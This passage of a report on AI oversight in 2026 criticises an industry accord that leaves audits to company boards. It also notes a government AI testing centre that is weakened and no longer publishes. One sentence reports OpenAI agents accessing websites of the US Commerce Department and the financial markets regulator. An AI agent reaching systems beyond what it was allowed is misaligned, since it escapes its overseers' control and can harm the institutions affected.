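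Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the country's financial markets regulator. Amodei is more positive and says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation.

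Internal controls may well reduce accidents at a company whose leaders want to prevent them, but they offer much less protection against a leader who wants humanity replaced, especially one who controls the board.

The government has its own testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which belongs to the Commerce Department but is meant to be independent. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If it found a company's system dangerous, the public might have no way of knowing.
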